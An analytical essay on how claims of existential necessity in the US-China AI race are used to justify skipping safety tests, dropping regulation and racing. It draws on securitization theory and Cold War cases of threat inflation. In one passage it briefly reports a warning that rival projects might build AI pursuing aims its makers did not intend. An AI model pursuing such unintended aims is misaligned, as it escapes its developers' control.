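# How Appeals to Existential Necessity Justify Risky Moves in AI Competition

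## What the argument from a rival's progress claims

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often justify a risk by arguing that a rival's progress threatens something essential, such as national security or democratic government, and that caution would let the rival win. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

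The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. But he argued that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, a limit that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines. Amodei warned that if they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Trump cited China as a reason to keep going and Amodei cited it as a reason to limit the slowdown, but on both views there is a point past which falling behind China is worse than the danger of moving fast.

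### Basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A few companies build it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A safeguard is a test, rule, limit or delay meant to reduce the harm an AI system could do, such as a month of checks before release or a law requiring companies to report accidents. A risky move is an act that raises the chance of serious harm, such as skipping those checks or repealing that law.

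A lead is the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do today. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year US lead and suggested that the country could perhaps use six months of it to make its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. He hoped that export controls, which restrict what China can buy, would create such a lead, but admitted that the plan might be futile.

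Some people fear that AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. A state would have this advantage if its AI could disable every other country's weapons while protecting its own. That is more than a lead, such as a company has when it makes the best chatbot of the season.

A necessity claim is the argument that a threat to survival leaves no acceptable choice but a risky move.

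### Four premises and a conclusion

Speakers seldom set out a necessity claim in full. Written out, the version about a rival in AI runs as follows:

1. The rival is close to winning.
2. Its victory would be disastrous and hard to reverse.
3. The safeguard under discussion would cost lead, and enough of it to matter.
4. Nothing less risky would keep the rival from winning.

Conclusion: the risky move is permitted, or even required.

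The argument may claim that a rival's progress permits a company to drop a test, which gives the company an excuse for doing so. A stronger version claims that the company is required to drop the test and would be at fault for keeping it.

In public debate, people tend to state one premise and let the audience fill in the others. Trump's remark is only about the stakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, spoke about the consequences of delay when he warned in August 2026 that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership (quoted in The Patriot Post's *AI*, 2026). The argument depends on all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false.

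**Is the rival close?** The answer depends on what one measures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US lead over China at a few months in research but several years in computing power. The argument fails if the rival is far behind. For example, a government that cancels a year of safety tests to stay ahead of a rival ten years behind takes an unnecessary risk, however terrible that rival's victory would be.

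The argument assumes that a rival's victory would be disastrous and hard to reverse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this most strongly when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Amodei agreed about the danger. He argued that Chinese projects might build AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and that even if they avoided this, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Other speakers have milder harms in mind, such as losing a market or an argument about norms, which a country can survive. Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on the US and China, argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026),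 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, see the race mainly as an economic one.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has shown how a better model leads to military domination. He wants to know in which capability China would lead, by how much and for how long, and whether the advantage would hold up outside a benchmark and against countermeasures. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a good model. China would meet his test if it could mount cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Taking first place in October and losing it to the next American release in December would not be enough. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion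 of Control* contains a similar objection, that US policy came to rest on the fear of China gaining "unspecified advantages" from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

**Would the safeguard meaningfully shorten the lead?** Amodei's budget subtracts a 6-month delay from a 24-month lead, leaving 18 months. That is right only if the delay saves the leader no time elsewhere and leaves the rival's speed unchanged, and there are reasons to doubt both. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months by the autumn of 2026. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to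 steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own, a practice called distillation.

The lead lost is therefore the delay, minus the setbacks it prevents, minus the time the rival also loses. In an invented example, if a six-month delay prevents two months of setbacks and slows the rival by three months, the developer loses one month of lead. The argument fails if, for example, an eight-week test catches a fault that would have forced a ten-week withdrawal from the market, because the developer then loses no lead by testing. Nobody yet has good figures for a real case. Parrack says only that pacing "may" reduce speed little or not at all, and the AI Futures Project put its proposals together in about a week. Both also favour pacing, or consider it a good idea on safety grounds.

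**Would nothing less risky do?** One alternative to racing is to stop the rival from stealing one's models. Parrack argues that the US lead is close to an illusion if China can copy it overnight by taking model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another alternative is to slow down together. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, called for the United States and China to do so. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two governments have since set up a dialogue on how to test advanced models and how to communicate about serious incidents, without committing to slow development.

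Alternatives count against the argument only if they work. The Patriot Post, a conservative publication, objects that smugglers get chips into China anyway, that Chinese firms can rent computing power abroad, and that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Amodei himself thinks an agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

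Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would instead pause AI research and development, try hard for an international deal, and resume only if the deal failed and China seemed determined to race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the short US lead allows, so the United States probably cannot do it without China. Others cite the same short lead as a reason to hurry. Their argument fails when, for example, guarding a laboratory's models against theft would protect the lead as well as skipping safety tests would, without endangering the public.

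Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. Suppose someone gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and gives each later premise 80 per cent on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A defender of the risky move may be right that 41 per cent is enough when the alternative is subjection to a hostile power, but the defender is then comparing two gambles instead of claiming necessity, and has to count the harm that the safeguard was there to prevent. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength.

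### The kinds of risky move

The argument can support several quite different acts:

- A company shortens or skips safety tests, or releases a model earlier than it had planned.
- A government repeals a rule on AI or declines to make one.
- Armed forces put AI into use sooner, with less testing or less human control.
- A state puts pressure on the rival, by cutting off its supplies or by threatening it.

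Sometimes the argument is simply a call to move faster. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a "sprint to superintelligence" to build AI far more capable than people before China could.

Pressure on a rival can provoke a dangerous response, though it may look like the cautious choice because it requires no cut in testing at home. Amodei's essay combined a call for outside evaluators inside AI companies with a request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile reply. According to a 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard, if Beijing came to believe that American companies were nearing AGI, Chinese leaders could decide to move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the gap became lasting.

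Each move needs its own argument. A good argument that the United States should withhold chips from China does not justify an American company skipping a test. Running the test may not reduce any lead, and the chip controls may be the less risky option that makes skipping it unnecessary.

### Whether the claim is true and whether the speaker believes it

Much of the dispute in September 2026 was about motive. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, told Amodei to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and said that AI companies faced heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, and noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to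 sell shares to the public. On the other side, a petition signer who writes the blog Eyes Above The Waves (2026) vouched for the sincerity of the other signers they knew. These claims may all be accurate, but they don't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous or whether China is about to overtake the United States.

A necessity claim can be true or false, whether or not the speaker believes it. For example, an executive might tell legislators that a compulsory three-month test would give a foreign rival a permanent lead.

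- The executive believes this and is right. The legislators face a real necessity, and they have an honest witness.
- The executive believes it and is wrong, perhaps because of poor reports about the rival. Nobody has lied, so a search for bad faith will find nothing, and the legislators may give up a useful test.
- The executive does not believe it and is right. The company wants to avoid the expense of the test, and the rival would in fact win. If the legislators discover the motive and dismiss the warning, they make a serious mistake.
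- The executive does not believe it and is wrong. This is deception, and the legislators lose the test for the company's convenience.

Strategic framing means presenting a matter as a threat because doing so benefits the speaker, whether or not the threat is real. It can occur in any of the four cases, since people may sincerely believe claims that also benefit them. A warning from someone who gains by giving it is weak evidence, because a listener could expect to hear it even if there were no danger. This is a reason to look for better evidence, not to conclude that the warning is false.

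The same caution applies to accusations from abroad. Qi's (2026) article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say that both American camps want to contain China and preserve US technological dominance. The newspaper has its own interest in that reading. Even if the experts are right about American motives, a Chinese lead might still be dangerous.

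## How calling something a threat to survival licenses exceptional measures

A claim of necessity has no effect until someone with the power to act accepts it. An executive who wants to skip a safety test may need the board's consent, and a president who wants a crash programme needs money from Congress. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the process by which speakers persuade people that an issue threatens survival and warrants exceptional measures.

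### The theory and its five parts

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They belonged to the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Other scholars wanted to widen the idea of security from armies and borders to poverty, human rights and the environment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the Copenhagen researchers worried about this because talk of security tends to put the state in charge and to encourage responses that escape legal and political control. They kept the old link between security and survival, and asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival.

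*Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) treats calling something a security problem as what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a speech act, an utterance that changes something as well as describing it. Two people who say "I do" at their wedding become married by saying it. Similarly, Wæver argues, an official who calls a development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The official is asking to bypass the ordinary political process, in which people debate an issue and weigh it against other goals.

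The theory has five parts:

- The speaker declares that something is in danger. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a general.
- The referent object is the thing that the speaker says is in danger. It is often a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species.
- The existential threat is the danger that could destroy the referent object.
- The exceptional measure is a step that ordinary rules would not allow, such as detention without trial.
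- The audience is the group whose agreement the speaker needs.

The reaction to terrorism after September 2001 contains all five elements. Political leaders told voters and legislators that terrorists threatened the nation, and obtained mass surveillance and limits on civil rights. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year, but governments do not suspend civil rights to prevent them.

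### Aschenbrenner's essay in five parts

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on AI, in June 2024. His argument about China, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, fits the theory closely.

Aschenbrenner held no public office, and his authority came from having worked at OpenAI, which dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI regarded this as a leak. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he also had money at stake.

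Aschenbrenner's referent object is the "free world", led by the United States. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman applies securitization theory to the essay and counts 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he finds only one that clearly refers to the danger of AI to humanity, while three describe a race with China. These counts are crude, because a writer can care about humanity without using the word. But Aschenbrenner says explicitly that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

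The threat Aschenbrenner describes is that the Chinese Communist Party gets superintelligence first. He argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the technology that let a US-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thinks it would probably even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, so the dictatorship might never end. He admits that he does not know what the Party intends, but infers the danger from its record, including the internment of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

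The exceptional measure is a national project. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) notes that Aschenbrenner expects the state to absorb the leading AI laboratories by 2027 or 2028, although it quotes him as saying that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry". He thus sees the project as an exception to his own principles. He also rejects the main alternative, a safety treaty with China, as "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

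Aschenbrenner writes above all for the US government, but also for San Francisco's AI researchers, whom he accuses of ignoring national security. At least one official body came to a similar view. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up work on AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay appeared the same year, but that does not prove that he persuaded the commission's members. The commission also only advises Congress, so it could not start such a programme itself.

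Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to use part of it for safety. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no room for this, and he concedes that in a tight race both sides would be "forced to throw any caution by the wayside". His plan is to hurry now so that the country has time to be careful later.

Futerman doubts that the careful phase would ever come. He argues that once people believe national survival depends on supremacy in AI, they will race even if no real competitor exists, and that governments do not usually respond to such issues by slowing down. Aschenbrenner's essay gives this worry some support. He wrote that the Chinese leadership had not yet woken up to AGI, so an open American mobilisation might have helped to create the rival he feared. But he also expected rapid progress and trillion-dollar investments to alert Beijing whatever Washington did, in which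 case quieter language would have gained the United States little.

### Who has to agree

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use the term "securitizing move" for a speaker's attempt to present something as a threat to survival. The move becomes a securitization "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Acceptance also matters in practice, because a speaker who declares an emergency still needs other people to vote for the money, obey the orders or tolerate the broken rule.

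Wæver's example of failure is the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the governments there had treated unwanted change as a threat to the state and had suppressed it, in the last resort with help from Soviet tanks. As their economies kept failing, the ruling elites lost confidence in their own account of the world. When the final crisis came, nobody wanted to be the one who called for order. The governments still had police and soldiers, but they had lost their most important audience, their own inner circle.

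It is often harder to tell whether an audience has agreed. *'Securitization' revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, reviews criticisms of this part of the theory. The 1998 book requires only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, which gives researchers little to measure. Some look for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot. Researchers have also concentrated on successful cases, so they know less about why audiences refuse.

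Speakers may face several audiences at once. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win public support for invading Iraq, but Parliament agreed, and that was enough. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for those whose agreement gives the speaker the power to act. An opinion poll can therefore be a poor guide to whether a necessity claim will succeed. If a company's safety policy allows the board to waive a test, the board is the enabling audience, and its members might accept a warning about China that most of the public would reject.

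Thierry Balzacq has also challenged the idea that the word "security" is powerful in itself. He argues that speakers persuade with metaphors, images and emotions as well, and that circumstances affect which speakers people listen to. For example, a senator's warning that China is about to overtake the United States in AI would probably have more effect the week after a Chinese laboratory released the world's best model than the week after an American one did.

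Other researchers have found that exceptional measures do not always need a dramatic speech. Basaran, whose work Balzacq and his co-authors discuss, showed that states used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports. Similarly, a defence ministry could halve the testing period for an AI system by revising a procurement form, and someone who looked only for speeches about survival would miss the change.

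### Whether the threat is real

A common complaint about the theory is that it does not cover whether the threat exists. An issue is securitized when the audience accepts the claim, even if the claim is false. Balzacq and his colleagues give the example of George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. But a correct warning about an approaching enemy fleet would also have a speaker, a referent object, a threat, an exceptional measure and an audience. Finding these parts in Aschenbrenner's essay therefore shows how he seeks consent, but not whether superintelligence would let China dominate the world.

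The fact that people construct security issues does not mean the danger is exaggerated, though some writers are too quick to infer that it is. Futerman imagines a country whose power station kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might well bomb the launch site. Futerman rightly concludes that the number of deaths does not determine what counts as a security matter. But the missile also reveals hostile intent and suggests that more may follow, so the stronger reaction may be reasonable.

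Wæver's better defence of the theory is that treating a danger as a security issue can be a mistake even when the danger is real. Calling pollution a security threat, for example, attracts attention and money, but it also suggests there is an enemy, although polluters seldom intend to harm anyone's country, and it gives the main role to the state. Wæver also warns that people in power can easily use the label for their own purposes. He therefore recommends "less security, more politics". Some critics reply that the climate crisis is dire enough to need emergency treatment.

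In AI, this dispute concerns the premise that nothing less risky would work. A government could believe every warning about Chinese espionage and respond with an ordinary law on computer security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Makers of drugs and aircraft have similar duties, and nobody had to declare an emergency to impose them. They think that registering and controlling every system above a certain capability, by contrast, would probably require people to accept AI as a security threat first. Whether an exceptional measure is also morally permissible is a further question, which Rita Floyd addresses in her theory of just securitization, the basis of *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*

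### When humanity is the thing in danger

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's referent object, the thing to be protected, is humanity. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for cases like this, where the referent object is larger than a state. The audience is also different, because there is no world government to act for humanity and the speaker has to persuade the great powers instead.

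Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why such appeals fail. His abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing stories. In one, a technology endangers everyone, and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival endangers the nation, which must become stronger. When the second story prevails, Sears argues, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and the great powers put their own security ahead of humanity's survival.

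He says which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups that support each story are, and what political leaders believe about the threats. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–1972, and AI since 2014. In Futerman's account of the atomic case, scientists asked for international control, but governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared nuclear weapons.

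Three cases is a small sample, and the AI case was unfinished when Sears wrote. Scholars also disagree about how often these appeals have failed. Futerman, who draws on a longer list of cases in Sears's work, counts the ozone hole, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. A treaty that stops new countries from getting nuclear weapons but leaves existing arsenals in place could be counted as a success or a failure.

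The failures have other explanations too. Uchaev and Kvartalnov draw on ideas about time, since anyone who speaks of an existential threat implies that humanity's time may run out. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because they need ontological security, a stable sense of who they are. If so, a state might keep its weapons even if it no longer feared its rival, because being a nuclear power had become part of its identity.

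Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that national and global security conflict less often than Sears's two stories suggest. A government that forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies also makes the models harder for terrorists to get. The United States gave up its biological weapons to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, and this made the world safer. But a government that decides a rival is about to build a decisive AI system might bomb the rival's data centres. They think the results depend more on which danger the speaker describes and which measures follow than on whether the speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity.

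Futerman is more pessimistic. He thinks a national framing rules out most of the best options, including a moratorium and a single international project. The new US-China dialogue suggests that rivals can still discuss shared dangers, but it includes no commitment to slow down, so it does not refute him.

### Counting the language of threat and race

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells based their article on 25 American texts and statements about AI. They came from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the media, represented by CNN and The New York Times. The researchers marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They then sorted the language into three kinds:

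| Kind of language | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something that must survive, often from a named enemy | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 report |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can manage and adjust | Trade-offs with other goals | A 2024 State Department statement |

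The two longer official texts in the table differ sharply. In Biden's order, 20.32 per cent of all codes were for regulation and 1.60 per cent for militarization. In the report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 3.34 per cent were for regulation and 10.67 per cent for militarization. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

Across all 25 texts, the code "risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times, and "threat" did so 7 times. Part of the reason is that the researchers used "risk" more often, 1,135 times against 383 for "threat". But regulation still accompanied a larger share of the uses of "risk", about 5.8%, compared with about 1.8% for "threat". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once.

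Technical groups more often described AI as a danger to humanity, but not all of them asked for emergency powers. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and recommended research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as risk language and the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction as threat language. They place Aschenbrenner among those who use threat language on behalf of a nation. They prefer risk language because it makes cooperation easier, but admit it can make people feel permanently insecure.

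The sample is too small to show how American officials in general talk about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which left out many routine documents about AI. Their comparison of the commission's report with Biden's order can't isolate a single cause, because the two came from different kinds of institution, in different years and under different presidents. They suggest that both the institution and the president's politics matter, but they call the evidence on politics inconclusive. One of Donald Trump's orders, from 2020, mostly used risk language. The sample also predates Trump's second term. Finally, the theory requires evidence that an audience agreed with the speakers, which word counts don't provide.

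*Mainframes*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used a much larger sample. It searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because coverage of other aspects of AI grew faster.

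The researchers also recorded why people used the language. Most used it to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the idea of a race. In the United States, those calling for change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. These figures end before the current generation of AI models. They also cover much milder language than a necessity claim, such as a journalist's mention of a "battle for talent" between two companies, which does not imply that anyone's survival is at stake.

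Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of a US-China AI arms race often relies on racial ideas. One is the "clash of civilizations", which treats East and West as opposed cultures and so makes cooperation seem impossible. Others are the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that Asians would overrun the West, and techno-Orientalism, which portrays Asia as technologically advanced and menacing. If McInerney is right, some audiences may accept a warning about China on less evidence than they would demand for one about another country.

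Such prejudice would make the audience's agreement weaker evidence for the warning, but the warning could still be true. Aschenbrenner's contest between the "free world" and the "authoritarian powers" does resemble a clash of civilizations, but his evidence against the Communist Party consists of a government's actions, which readers can check.

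## How Cold War governments overstated and understated their rivals

Claims that a rival makes a risky move necessary usually depend on estimates of work that outsiders cannot see. The United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts of Soviet strength, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union actually had. American analysts made large errors in both directions, and some of their overestimates were partly reactions to earlier underestimates.

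### Threat inflation and its causes

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, examined how George W. Bush's administration persuaded Americans that Iraq was dangerous enough to invade. Any assessment of a threat involves some uncertainty, and a prudent official may lean towards the gloomier reading. Chaim Kaufmann, a political scientist, wanted to separate this ordinary caution from threat inflation. By his definition, officials inflate a threat if they do any of the following:

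- They make claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- They choose the worst case on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- They demand less proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones.
- They argue in a circle, for example by citing a ruler's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and then citing the weapons as evidence of hostility.

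A forecast can be badly wrong without being inflated. If a rival starts building ten submarines and later cancels five, an analyst who forecast ten made a reasonable mistake.

Secrecy is one cause of threat inflation. Rivals hide their weapons programmes, so analysts fill the gaps with assumptions. Their own government's secrecy then stops outsiders from correcting them. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* points out that President Dwight Eisenhower knew it was not. But his evidence came partly from secret spy flights, which he did not want to reveal.

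Analysts also tend to plan for the worst case. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, Raymond Garthoff explains that they considered this prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while they believed an overestimate would only lead the country to buy too much insurance. But combining worst-case assumptions compounds the exaggeration. Suppose a rival most likely has four factories, each making 50 bombers a year. An analyst who raises both figures by half, to six factories and 75 bombers, will forecast 450 bombers a year instead of 200. Garthoff adds that American estimators rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to the United States. If it was, an overestimate could help create the threat it described.

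Some sources have a stake in how a government judges a rival. Before the Iraq war, the US government paid for intelligence from defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall. CIA and military analysts repeatedly warned that these sources were unreliable. Domestic groups can have a stake too. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that the benefits of expansive foreign policies go to a few groups, which promote themselves by inflating threats, while the costs are spread too widely to create an organised opposition. For example, an air force that wants bombers has more reason than any single taxpayer to argue about the enemy's bombers.

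Finally, senior officials control which intelligence the public sees. Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one dissent, the State Department's analysts concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for nuclear use. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion. Kaufmann thinks this control of information was probably necessary to get the country into the war.

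### The race against a German bomb

German scientists discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus could be split. The next year, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Franklin Roosevelt to support research on a chain reaction. Both men feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In October 1941, Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme, which became the Manhattan Project.

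Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in their July 2022 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. In June 1942 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons, so it decided against a crash programme. The United States carried on with its own, and in 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

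Belfield and Ruhl still think the American scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942, because they knew so little about the German programme. This was not threat inflation by Kaufmann's definition, because any disinterested physicist would have considered a German bomb plausible. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany still had many of the world's best nuclear scientists.

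By the end of 1944, the threat of a German atomic bomb no longer justified building an Allied one. Allied investigators had found German scientific papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up. In 1985 he recalled that his whole reason for being there had disappeared. Very few of his colleagues left. According to Rotblat, some stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

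Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test of the bomb. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Truman's government dropped two atomic bombs in August. Whether or not the war with Japan justified the bombings, it was a different reason from the one that had persuaded Roosevelt to start the project. A project can continue after the claim of necessity used to justify it stops being true, and someone then has to ask whether the new reasons would have been enough to start it.

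### The Soviet bomb of 1949 and NSC-68

American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. According to History on the Net, Truman's administration did not expect a Soviet bomb before mid-1950 at the earliest, and the CIA thought mid-1953 more likely. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had guessed more accurately at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years. Soviet spies had stolen secrets from the Manhattan Project, so an estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb without those secrets would have been too long, even if the analysts had judged Soviet science correctly.

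Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. The review produced *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council report of April 1950, written mainly by the State Department official Paul Nitze. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a massive surprise atomic attack, and therefore called for a rapid military build-up.

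The forecast of Soviet bombs was fairly accurate. The National Security Council expected 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and 200 in mid-1954. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by an Indian campaign for nuclear disarmament, gives 5 for 1950 and 150 for 1954. Its figures for the three years between fall within the Council's expected range. The table cites no source, and Garthoff says the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. Either way, the forecast was much more accurate than the later ones for bombers and missiles. The same table lists 2,063 American warheads for 1954.

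The report's warning about what the Soviets would do with the bombs was more doubtful. The CIA had judged that even 200 would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Garthoff reports that Nitze's group used the agency's number but ignored this judgement. The military intelligence services and the State Department's analysts had objected to the judgement, and two months later the CIA gave way under pressure. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said that the report's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”* recounts. His remark is good evidence of strategic framing, though he may also have believed the warning.

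*From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh, 2007) treats the early estimates of the Soviet threat as one of three cases of threat inflation, along with Vietnam and Iraq. But Nitze's warnings seemed justified in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval. American defence spending more than tripled over the next three years.

No Soviet attack came in 1954, but this does not prove that the report was wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* explains that the recommended build-up was meant to "postpone and avert" the danger expected that year. A warning like this is hard to test, since its supporters can count peace as a success. Garthoff found a more telling pattern from 1946 to 1952, when American analysts kept describing what the Soviets might be able to do in an attack one and a half to two years ahead. As time passed,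 the analysts moved the date later by the same amount.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. The other intelligence agencies accepted the figure. The forecast led to a public outcry that a "bomber gap" put the country in danger, and the United States enlarged its own bomber fleet over the same years. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used to refuel other aircraft.

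Analysts had known too little about Soviet factories and guessed at what Soviet generals would want. From 1956, the U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet Union. CIA analysts used the photographs and other technical evidence to estimate how many aircraft the factories could be making, and by 1958 the estimates no longer showed a bomber gap.

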